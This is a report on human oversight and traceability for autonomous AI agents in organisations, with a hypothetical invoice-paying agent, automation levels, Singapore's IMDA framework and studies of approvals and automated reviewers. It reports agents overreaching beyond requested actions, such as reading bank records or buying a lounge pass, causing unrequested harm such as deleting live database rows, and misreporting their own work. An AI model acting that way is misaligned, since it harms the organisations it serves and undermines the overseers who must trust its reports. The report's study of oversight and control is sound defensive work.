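# Human oversight and decision traceability for autonomous AI in organisations

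## What changes when software takes decisions inside an organisation

Human oversight of AI agents is the arrangements through which people in an organisation limit what software may do on its own, check some of what it does and answer for the result. Decision traceability is the ability to establish afterwards what an agent decided, on what inputs, under whose authority and with what result. Both have become more important because organisations now let software pay invoices, change other software and answer customers. Employees used to make these decisions, and a manager who had a question could ask them.

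An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. A tool call is a single action the agent takes through a tool, such as one database query or one payment. Most current agents are built around a language model, which can only produce text on its own. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes a request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a supplier number and an amount. The software checks whether the agent has permission, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), a study of how public documents describe the controls on agents, calls this software the harness. The harness provides much of an organisation's practical control because it holds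 the passwords, can refuse any request the model writes, and produces the log, an automatic, time-stamped record of events.

### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical distributor receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. Its agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier in the company's files, compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, and then either pays it or passes it to the accounts staff. The agent may pay alone only when the amount is under 5,000 euros and the company already knows the supplier. This rule is a boundary, a limit that the organisation sets in advance on what an agent may do alone, by type of action, amount, data or destination. An invoice outside the boundary, such as one for 7,000 euros or one from a new supplier, is an exception. Escalation means that the agent or a monitoring system passes an exception to a named person. In this example,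 9,000 invoices a month fall inside the boundary and 1,000 fall outside it.

Companies automated invoice payment long before they had agents. A conventional program pays when the supplier number, order number and amount all match, and stops when any of them does not. Its programmers chose every branch, the same input gives the same output, and anyone can read the rule to see why it paid. An agent is useful for the invoices that such a program rejects, such as one that spells the supplier's name differently or bills two deliveries together. It handles these with something closer to judgement, and the steps it takes can vary from one invoice to the next.

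That variability makes boundaries harder to draw. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) note that agents adapt to context and behave differently in a chain with other agents than in isolated tests. Even the distributor's simple rule has a weakness. Ordinary software can check whether an amount is below 5,000 euros, but whether the company "knows" the supplier may depend on how the agent reads a name and a letterhead. If so, the agent's own judgement helps determine whether a person ever reviews that judgement.

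A model that only advises poses a milder problem than an agent that acts. If the model recommends paying the wrong supplier, no money moves until an employee acts on the recommendation, so the employee has a chance to notice the error. People do accept bad advice from machines, often because checking takes more effort than agreeing. But as Shi and DiFranzo point out, an agent changes things in the outside world, such as by editing a file, submitting a form or altering a booking. An employee who discovers a week later that an agent paid the wrong supplier has to get the money back.

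### Approving, watching, or neither

Organisations can choose among three basic levels of human involvement in an agent's actions. Under prior approval, often called human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. Under supervision, or human on the loop, the agent acts without asking while a person watches and can intervene. With no human in the process, the agent acts unwatched, though somebody may examine the results later. The distributor uses prior approval for its 1,000 exceptions and has no human in the process for the other 9,000 payments, unless an employee also watches them live.

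These distinctions come from engineering research that is almost fifty years old. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank studied how people and computers could share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The outline below shows the scale alongside the nearest modern arrangements.

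| Level | What the computer does | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No automation |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, a short list, or one suggestion | A model that only advises |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Prior approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Supervision |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Supervision |
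| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | No human in the process |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | No human in the process |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No human in the process |

The match is approximate. Level 7 amounts to supervision only if the person reads the notices in time to step in. The upper levels are still worth telling apart because they differ in what people can find out. Level 8 requires a record, since a computer cannot answer a question about last month's payments unless they were recorded. At level 9, the agent chooses which cases to escalate, so a week without escalations could mean that nothing went wrong or that the agent failed to recognise a problem.

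The 2000 paper also divided automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level for each. The distributor might let its agent read and compare documents unsupervised but require approval for the payment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to look first at how a given level affects the person, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then at the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors. They were wary of high automation of decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. Their advice applies fairly well to agents, but the designer of an autopilot knows in advance which functions it will perform, whereas an agent with a dozen tools can combine them in ways that nobody listed. It therefore makes more sense to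 assign a level to each type of action than to the agent as a whole.

### Why approval of every step is under strain

Having a person approve every tool call in advance would be the most cautious arrangement, and it is workable for short tasks, but agents' tasks are no longer short. The usual measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

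In March 2025 that point lay at about an hour for the best models. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. Sixteen hours is two working days for a person. An agent doing a job that long makes many tool calls, and METR finds that agents typically work several times faster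 than people on the tasks they complete. Somebody who approves each call has to stay at the desk throughout and read every request closely enough to judge it, which uses up much of the time the organisation hoped to save. People also tend to delegate more as they gain experience with an agent.

For the distributor, the problem is volume. If each invoice takes six tool calls, the agent makes 60,000 calls a month, and one employee working 160 hours would have to approve more than six a minute. Approving only the payments, at two minutes each, would still take about 333 hours a month, slightly more than two full-time employees work.

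METR states that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so it should not be read as the time for which an agent can safely run alone. The tasks are self-contained and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human comparison is with somebody new to the work, such as a freelance contractor, who lacks the background of an established employee. An agent also fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon. These failures can cluster on particular tasks, so an organisation cannot assume that an agent which fails at a job will manage it on the next try. An agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of around that length and always failed on another third.

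Models have done worse in tests of less tidy work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for its employees. According to a summary by Newsroom America, METR itself asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The summary adds that newer models were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while those of a year before were clearly below it.

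None of these results gives the error rate of an agent that pays invoices, which is a far shorter and more repetitive job. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks. A 99% success rate would still be a modest standard for the distributor, because it would mean 90 wrong payments a month among the 9,000 that no employee sees.

### Tracing, explaining and monitoring

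Finding those 90 payments requires traceability. People easily confuse this with explainability, which concerns why a model produced a given output, and with monitoring, which concerns what is happening now. Suppose the distributor's agent pays 4,200 euros on an invoice that imitates a known supplier's but lists a fraudster's bank account.

If the company only monitors the agent, an employee may see the payment on a live screen, notice that the account looks odd and call the bank within minutes. But the screen doesn't save anything, so a month later nobody can find out which document the agent had read or whether other payments went to the same account.

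If the company had only explainability, an engineer could test the model on similar invoices and show that a familiar name and logo count for more in its matching than a changed account number. This would help prevent another fraud, but it would not establish what the supplier file contained on the day of the payment, who had authorised the agent to pay up to 5,000 euros, or where the money went.

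If the company has traceability but no human oversight, it has the invoice, the supplier entry the agent retrieved, the model version, the limit in force at the time, the name of the manager who set it, and the bank's reference for the transfer. No one was watching when the agent paid, and no one can explain why the model disregarded the change of account. The company can still search for other payments to that account, make its case to the bank, and work out whose decision allowed the agent to pay.

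Jenkins and colleagues similarly describe traceability as the ability to reconstruct the circumstances in which an agent acted, including the people, data, model versions and approvals involved. They treat explanations, logs and documentation as separate supports for oversight and argue that none of them secures legal compliance by itself. An explanation helps only if it is faithful to what the system did. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also write the account that justifies the action. An agent's statement that it "verified the supplier" is therefore another output to check against the log. Fuller logs also collect personal data and can become a means of watching staff and customers.

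### Why exception review depends on records

The accounts staff at the distributor see 1,000 invoices a month and know about the other 9,000 only from records. If the boundary is in the wrong place, or the agent mistakes new suppliers for known ones, the evidence is among the payments they never saw. In what Shi and DiFranzo call the reduced-supervision paradox, the less a person watches, the more accountability depends on the permissions, traces and stopping points that replace their supervision. Checking moves to other places and times, and some of it moves to people who had no part in the delegation, such as a supplier who has to prove that a payment never arrived.

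The exceptions need records too. A reviewer who receives an invoice for 7,000 euros with a one-line summary from the agent can judge little beyond the summary. Jenkins and colleagues argue that to oversee a system effectively, a person needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure for what happens next. Agents make each of these harder to secure. The decisive event may have occurred several tool calls earlier, in a log that another company controls. These are the considered views of specialists, and the workshop did not measure how often reviewers lack what they need.

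Records, in turn, depend on oversight. Even with a complete log, a wrong payment won't be corrected unless someone has the job of reading the log and the authority to act on it. Published descriptions of agents cover logs in much more detail than they cover that job. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents and recorded which controls each described clearly. Of these documents, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Forty made clear which tools the agent acted through, and 37 described traces of its actions. Only six specified a checkpoint before a consequential action, four a check independent of the agent, two a way to undo or repair the effects, and one a way for an affected person to challenge the action. Most of the remaining documents mentioned such controls without enough detail to show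 how they would work, as 40 of the 63 did for checkpoints.

One coder did most of the classification, and no second coder tested its reliability. The counts measure only documentation, and the companies behind these systems may have controls they do not publish, so the actual controls could be better. Buyers still have to work from the documentation. If the distributor chose its agent from material like this, it could usually learn which systems the agent can reach and what the log contains. It would have to ask the vendor at what point a payment waits for a person, and how to reverse a payment that should have waited.

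## Setting the limits within which an agent acts alone

A person reviews a payment before it goes out only if someone has already set a rule requiring it. At the distributor, the agent makes 9,000 payments a month that no employee sees, under the 5,000-euro limit and the known-supplier rule. Most of the company's control over the agent therefore depends on how well someone chose that limit and that rule.

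Singapore's government has published detailed guidance on how to choose these limits. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state agency, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, summarises the framework's four parts: limit an agent's powers at the outset, make people accountable for it, build technical controls, and inform and train its users. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework's case studies mostly describe companies' own arrangements, so they show where a company set its limits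 but give little evidence that those limits work.

### From a list of actions to a limit on each

The first step is to list everything the agent could do, which is usually more than its designers intended. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the freedom to decide how to reach a goal. The distributor wants its agent to read, compare and pay, but if the developers gave it an ordinary clerk's login to the accounting system, it can also create suppliers, change bank details and email anyone in the address book.

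Somebody then has to rank these actions. IMDA's factors for severity include how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent can access sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse the change. Its factors for likelihood include the complexity of the task, the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, and its exposure to untrusted material such as web pages.

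Dayos, a Singapore automation company, used a shorter test when it gave an agent its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases.

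Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible, which is debatable. An administrator can revoke access in a minute but cannot make the wrong person forget what they read. A ranking should therefore reflect whether the company can undo the consequences of an action, which is often harder than undoing the action itself. The distributor's ranking might look like this.

| Action | Worst likely harm | Can the company undo it? | Reach outside the company | Limit |
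|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice, order or delivery note | Small | Nothing to undo | None | Agent acts alone |
| Put an invoice on hold | A late payment | Yes | Slight | Agent acts alone |
| Email a supplier with a query | Disclosure of a price or contract term | No | Yes | Fixed wording, and only to the address on file |
| Pay a known supplier under 5,000 euros | Loss of the payment | Only if the recipient or bank cooperates | Yes | Agent acts alone, within cumulative limits |
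| Pay any other invoice | A larger loss | Only if the recipient or bank cooperates | Yes | Prior approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Loss of every later payment to that supplier | The entry, yes; the payments, no | Yes | Always refused |

Bank details come last because an agent that can edit them and also make payments could send money anywhere in two steps, each of which looks routine on its own. Accountants have long divided these two tasks between employees for the same reason. A company that ranks actions only one at a time will miss such combinations.

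### Putting the limits outside the agent

Once the ranking is done, the distributor can give the agent only the access it needs to do its job, a principle security engineers call least privilege. IMDA adds that an agent should not have wider permissions than the person who authorises it, and that permissions should generally expire after a set time or session. The drug company MSD similarly restricts agents built into other companies' software, keeping each inside its own vendor's product by default.

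A developer can write "never pay more than 5,000 euros" into the agent's instructions, or can program the payment system to reject anything larger. IMDA prefers the second method, especially for riskier actions, because a model can misread or disregard an instruction. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) extends this idea to the design of whole applications. A written specification sets out a "behavioral envelope" of permitted actions, and separate software between the agent and its tools enforces it, so safety does not depend on the agent following its instructions. The prototype demonstrates only selected parts of the design and does not show how it would perform in a company's accounts department.

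The most useful limit for the distributor may be to leave the bank account field out of the payment tool. The tool can accept a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, and take the bank account from the supplier file. An agent that is fooled by a forged letterhead then cannot send money to the account printed on it. It can still match an invoice to the wrong supplier, but the money goes to a business the company knows and can telephone.

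Some actions should be refused outright, with no option for a reviewer to approve them. For the distributor, these would include changing bank details, raising the agent's own limits and deleting log entries. An employee with a good reason to do one of these things can do it by hand, through the usual procedure. IMDA also recommends refusal by default when no approver can be reached or no policy covers the action.

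Software teams already set limits of this kind. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article from the AI company Anthropic about its customers, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous delete commands altogether. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, configured his agent so that it does not get automatic approval to message other people. An engineer at Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, checks every tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

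The company should test these limits before it relies on them, by having the agent attempt forbidden actions and confirming that the software blocks them. IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents in October 2026. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes.

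### When small payments add up

Suppose a supplier already on file starts sending 4,900-euro invoices for deliveries that never happened, each with a forged delivery note that the agent accepts. Twenty a day come to 98,000 euros, or 490,000 euros over a five-day week. Every payment is within the boundary, so the agent refers none of them to the accounts staff. Similar losses can occur without fraud, for example if the bank's confirmations get lost and the agent keeps paying the same invoice.

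A cap on the company's total daily payments would not necessarily help. If the 9,000 payments average 1,200 euros and are spread over 20 working days, the agent pays about 540,000 euros on a normal day. The cap must be well above that, perhaps 700,000 euros, to allow for busy days. On a normal day, the fraud would bring the total to only 638,000 euros, so the cap would not block it.

The limit that stops it is cumulative and applies to each supplier. If the agent may pay any one supplier at most 15,000 euros in any 30 days without approval, three false invoices go through, for 14,700 euros. The fourth would bring the total to 19,600, so the system sends it to a person. Details matter here:

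- The payment system has to keep the running total, because an agent that starts afresh with each invoice has no memory of the earlier ones.
- The total has to include payments by every copy of the agent, and payments still on their way, or several could pass the check at the same moment.
- The 30 days should roll forward. With calendar months, a supplier could collect 14,700 euros on the last day of March and the same again on the first of April.

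Some honest suppliers will exceed the standard limit of 15,000 euros a month. A packaging company that sends 40 invoices a month for 800 euros each bills 32,000, and the distributor might give it a limit of 48,000 based on its history. The higher limit spares the accounts staff a monthly interruption but leaves room for 16,000 euros of false invoices. Ten dishonest suppliers could also take 147,000 euros between them while each stayed under the standard limit. A separate cap on total payments to recently added suppliers would catch some of these schemes, but not those that use long-standing accounts.

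A rate limit mainly gives people more time to intervene. The agent normally makes about 56 payments an hour in an eight-hour day, so a ceiling of 100 an hour would rarely interfere with its work. If everything else failed, the hourly ceiling and the daily cap would limit losses to just under 500,000 euros in any one hour and 700,000 euros in a day.

In IMDA's framework, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a cumulative limit for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may use, which expenses qualify and the most it may transfer in total. That maximum is total base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Payroll suits this method unusually well because the company knows almost exactly what it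 will owe, whereas a distributor has to estimate.

### Naming an owner

Each limit reflects someone's judgement about acceptable loss, and that person should be identifiable. IMDA recommends that every agent have its own verifiable identity, issued from a central register, with a record of whether it acts independently or for a particular user. The register also helps prevent "agent sprawl", in which teams create agents faster than anyone tracks them.

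IMDA allows an organisation to tie this identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A department or supervising agent is not enough on its own, because staff need a specific person to call at night to stop the payments, and a supervising agent needs an owner too. The distributor would do better to name its head of accounts as the owner, with a deputy, and to transfer ownership formally when either leaves.

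Several people can share the work. In its case study for IMDA, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent system that drafts sections of reports. A use case owner is accountable for whether the system suits its purpose and has proper human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the system, and the employees who use a draft must check it first. At the distributor, the finance director might accept the maximum loss, the head of accounts might own the agent, and the IT department might maintain the software that enforces the limits. The head of accounts then could not raise a limit unnoticed, and the IT department would not have to guess how much money the company is willing to lose.

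Ownership is harder to settle when agents deal with other organisations. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that a member of Singapore's parliament raised the issue of a national digital identity infrastructure in November 2026. Jasmin Lau, a minister of state, replied that the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents.

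### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

Most organisations will want to start with tight limits and relax them later. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) describe four stages and argue that an agent should advance only when it has demonstrated reliability. The agent first only advises, then shares planning and execution with people, then carries out restricted tasks under review, and finally acts more freely within rules that people can audit. The paper's example, an agent that answers customer email, has not been tried in a real business.

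A company can measure how reliable an agent has been shown to be. If reviewers check a random sample of *n* payments and find no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. An error-free sample of 300 therefore puts the rate below 1%, which for the distributor could still mean as many as 90 wrong payments a month. To lower that upper limit to nine, reviewers would need an error-free sample of 3,000, which would take 100 hours to check at two minutes per payment.

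Even then, the result applies only to payments like those in the sample. A good record below 5,000 euros is weak evidence about invoices for 8,000, which may involve different suppliers and more complicated orders. Before raising the limit, the distributor could have the agent recommend decisions on the larger invoices while people still decide, and compare the two, though the comparison is useful only if the people actually check the invoices.

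GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, widened both who could use coding agents and which systems they could use them on. In October 2025 it gave its own employees two agents for use on lower-risk systems, without connections to external tools. It is extending access in stages to developers in other agencies, and then to outside contractors, after building central logging and a controlled way to connect the agents to approved tools.

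Any member of the accounts staff should be able to stop the agent, but only the owner, with evidence, should be able to expand what it does. Some events should also automatically trigger a review of the agent's limits. IMDA's examples include a new model, a modified tool, a change in the business, declining performance and a change in the law. A new model calls for particular caution because the clean sample of 3,000 payments came from the old one. IMDA's framework is itself due for change. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is reviewing its rules to take account of more autonomous agents.

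### How people loosen control in practice

The best public evidence on how people adjust an agent's freedom comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published by Anthropic, which sells such an agent. The paper draws on two sources. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link the individual calls into complete tasks. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions.

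New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets both increases as a shift from approving each action in advance to supervision, where people watch the agent and step in.

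Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then became somewhat shorter.

The agent also stopped itself, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause, and these causes were the most common.

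| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
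| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These reasons weaken the case for treating interruptions as oversight. Only about a third of interruptions involved context or corrections, and many of the others came from impatience or a change of plan. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting than average from the start, so the difference between the groups may overstate how much individual users changed.

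The agent's own stops are useful, but they cannot replace limits on what it may do alone. Only 11% of those stops were requests for approval, and an agent that has mistaken a fraudster for a known supplier has no reason to request it. Anthropic cautions that its agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Anthropic reports that 80% of tool calls in the wider sample came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower in complex work (67% of tool calls) than in the simplest tasks (87%). Anthropic's model, Claude, made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting the underlying data. In the cases they could check, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper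 bound. It also could not distinguish real actions from tests or detect later reviews in a customer's own systems.

The figures come from one provider, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls and almost all use of Claude Code. This strongly affects the 0.8% average for irreversible actions. The distributor's agent makes 60,000 tool calls a month, including 9,000 payments it makes alone. IMDA lists payments among irreversible actions, so by that definition 15% of the agent's calls are irreversible, almost 20 times Anthropic's average.

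Anthropic concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, since this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, but that does not make its argument wrong. A stronger reservation is that software is unusually easy to supervise, as Anthropic notes in its footnotes, because people can test and review it before release. The argument may therefore apply less well to actions such as bank transfers, which people cannot try out first.

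The study is also a little old. In February, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Vorwerck reports that by August the default was an automated reviewer, a separate model that checks each proposed action and blocks those that look harmful. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

### Whether setting limits counts as oversight

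Nobody looks at the 9,000 payments inside the boundary, so it is fair to ask whether the company oversees them at all. Managers have long delegated in this way. A purchasing clerk with authority to spend 5,000 euros does not ask before each order, and most people would still say that her manager supervises her. But a clerk may notice that a rule has stopped making sense and mention it, while an agent can apply the same rule 450 times a day without reporting a problem.

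The comparison with the clerk holds if software outside the agent enforces the limits, so that they work even when the agent is wrong. "Known supplier" meets this condition only when it means an entry in a file that the agent cannot edit. Someone with the authority to do so must also have accepted the worst loss that the limits allow. For the distributor, whose limit is 5,000 euros per payment, that loss is 700,000 euros in a day. If the finance director would refuse to sign for that amount, the company has not really decided on its limits.

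Limits also go out of date, and to notice this the owner needs to see payments within the limit as well as the exceptions. If 40 invoices a month usually fall between 4,800 and 5,000 euros and the number rises to 120, somebody may have worked out where the limit is. Supplier complaints, bank statements that do not match the accounts, and sample checks of ordinary payments can reveal other problems. These signals are useful only if the head of accounts has set aside time to review them and can tighten the limits the same day.

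Limits can also loosen because people are busy. When the queue of exceptions grows, the easy remedy is to raise the threshold, and the accounts staff who ask for this would have less work as a result. This is a good reason to have somebody outside the accounts team approve any increase. Users of Claude Code are in a similar position, since whoever grants the agent more freedom also saves time.

An expiry date would force the company to reconsider the limit. The finance director could approve the 5,000-euro limit for six months, after which it would lapse unless she renewed it. If the agent then lost all its autonomy, the accounts staff would face another 300 hours of work a month, and she would probably renew the limit without reading anything. If the limit fell to 1,000 euros instead, the inconvenience would be enough to get her attention, but the company could manage while she looked at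 the evidence.

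## Approving actions one at a time, and what reviewers miss

Under the distributor's limits, 1,000 invoices a month go to the accounts staff, who must approve each payment before it is made. This protects the company only if they would refuse a bad payment. At two minutes an invoice, the reviews take about 33 hours a month. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each would finish in under three hours, and the log would show the same approvals.

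### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they can change what happens, know enough about the situation and the possible remedies, are able to pay attention and carry out a decision, and want to reduce the risk. They draw on philosophy, law and psychology, and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

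Suppose a clerk at the distributor receives an invoice for 7,000 euros. To judge it, she needs the invoice, the order, the delivery note and any recent change to the supplier's bank details. She also needs a couple of minutes and enough experience to know what this supplier normally delivers. She can't rely on the agent's summary instead, because it would repeat any mistake the agent had made. Her refusal also has to stop the payment. If it only sends a query to a manager who always releases the money, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

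Refusing an action should take a reviewer no more effort than approving it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let its errors pass. A company can create the same problem without noticing if approval takes one click but refusal takes a form, a phone call and an argument with the purchasing department. Reviewers can also have a conflict of interest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person who approves an agent's action is often also the user who wants the task finished.

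### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Most of the evidence on approvals comes from software developers, whose agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares these approvals with auto mode, an automated reviewer that blocks tool calls it classes as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

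Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

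The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the automated reviewer allowed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
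| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, a person and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed. They would have refused about 17 if they had caught these at the same rate as the rest, which suggests that people and the automated reviewer tended to miss the same commands.

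This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with an automated reviewer beside them. They might read less carefully because they expected the machine to catch problems, or more carefully because they had fewer requests to read. Reviewers also need to let harmless commands through. Somebody who refused every command would have scored 100% on detection, and Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated reviewer stopped harmless commands.

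The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The automated reviewer's refusal rate did not change. At the distributor, 1,000 exceptions over 20 working days come to 50 a day, so if one clerk handles them all, she reaches 50 by the end of each day.

### How far to trust the comparison

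Anthropic commissioned and reported the experiment, and sells the product that contains the automated reviewer. It also promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done, and says business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes.

The testers were not working on their own systems and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 82.2% of those who answered said they were more willing to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised the position of the dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect differences between the people who had long sessions and those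 who had short ones.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Developers who work on fragile systems may keep manual approval for that reason, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm however well they reviewed each action.

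Even so, people at work would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the automated reviewer. Willison (2026), a software developer who comments on AI tools, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but noted that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. The experiment is good evidence that people are poor at catching a rare dangerous command in a long run of routine ones, but much weaker evidence of how well a clerk would review invoices.

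People did far better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Most of them allowed one low-risk action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68%.

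The plain descriptions and the short day probably helped. More than a third of the actions also deserved refusal, so participants had regular reminders that the assistant could overstep. The distributor's clerks would get few such reminders if nearly all their invoices were genuine.

In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participants. They still approved 46% of the overreach, so a shorter list did not make them noticeably stricter. A third group wrote rules in advance and did worst, blocking about 40% of the overreach. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When those rules sent overreach back to them, they approved two-thirds of it. This supports the distributor's decision to refuse changes to bank details outright, since asking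 a reviewer would probably end in approval.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can lead people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on wrong advice. The report cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the screen and whether people expect to answer for the result.

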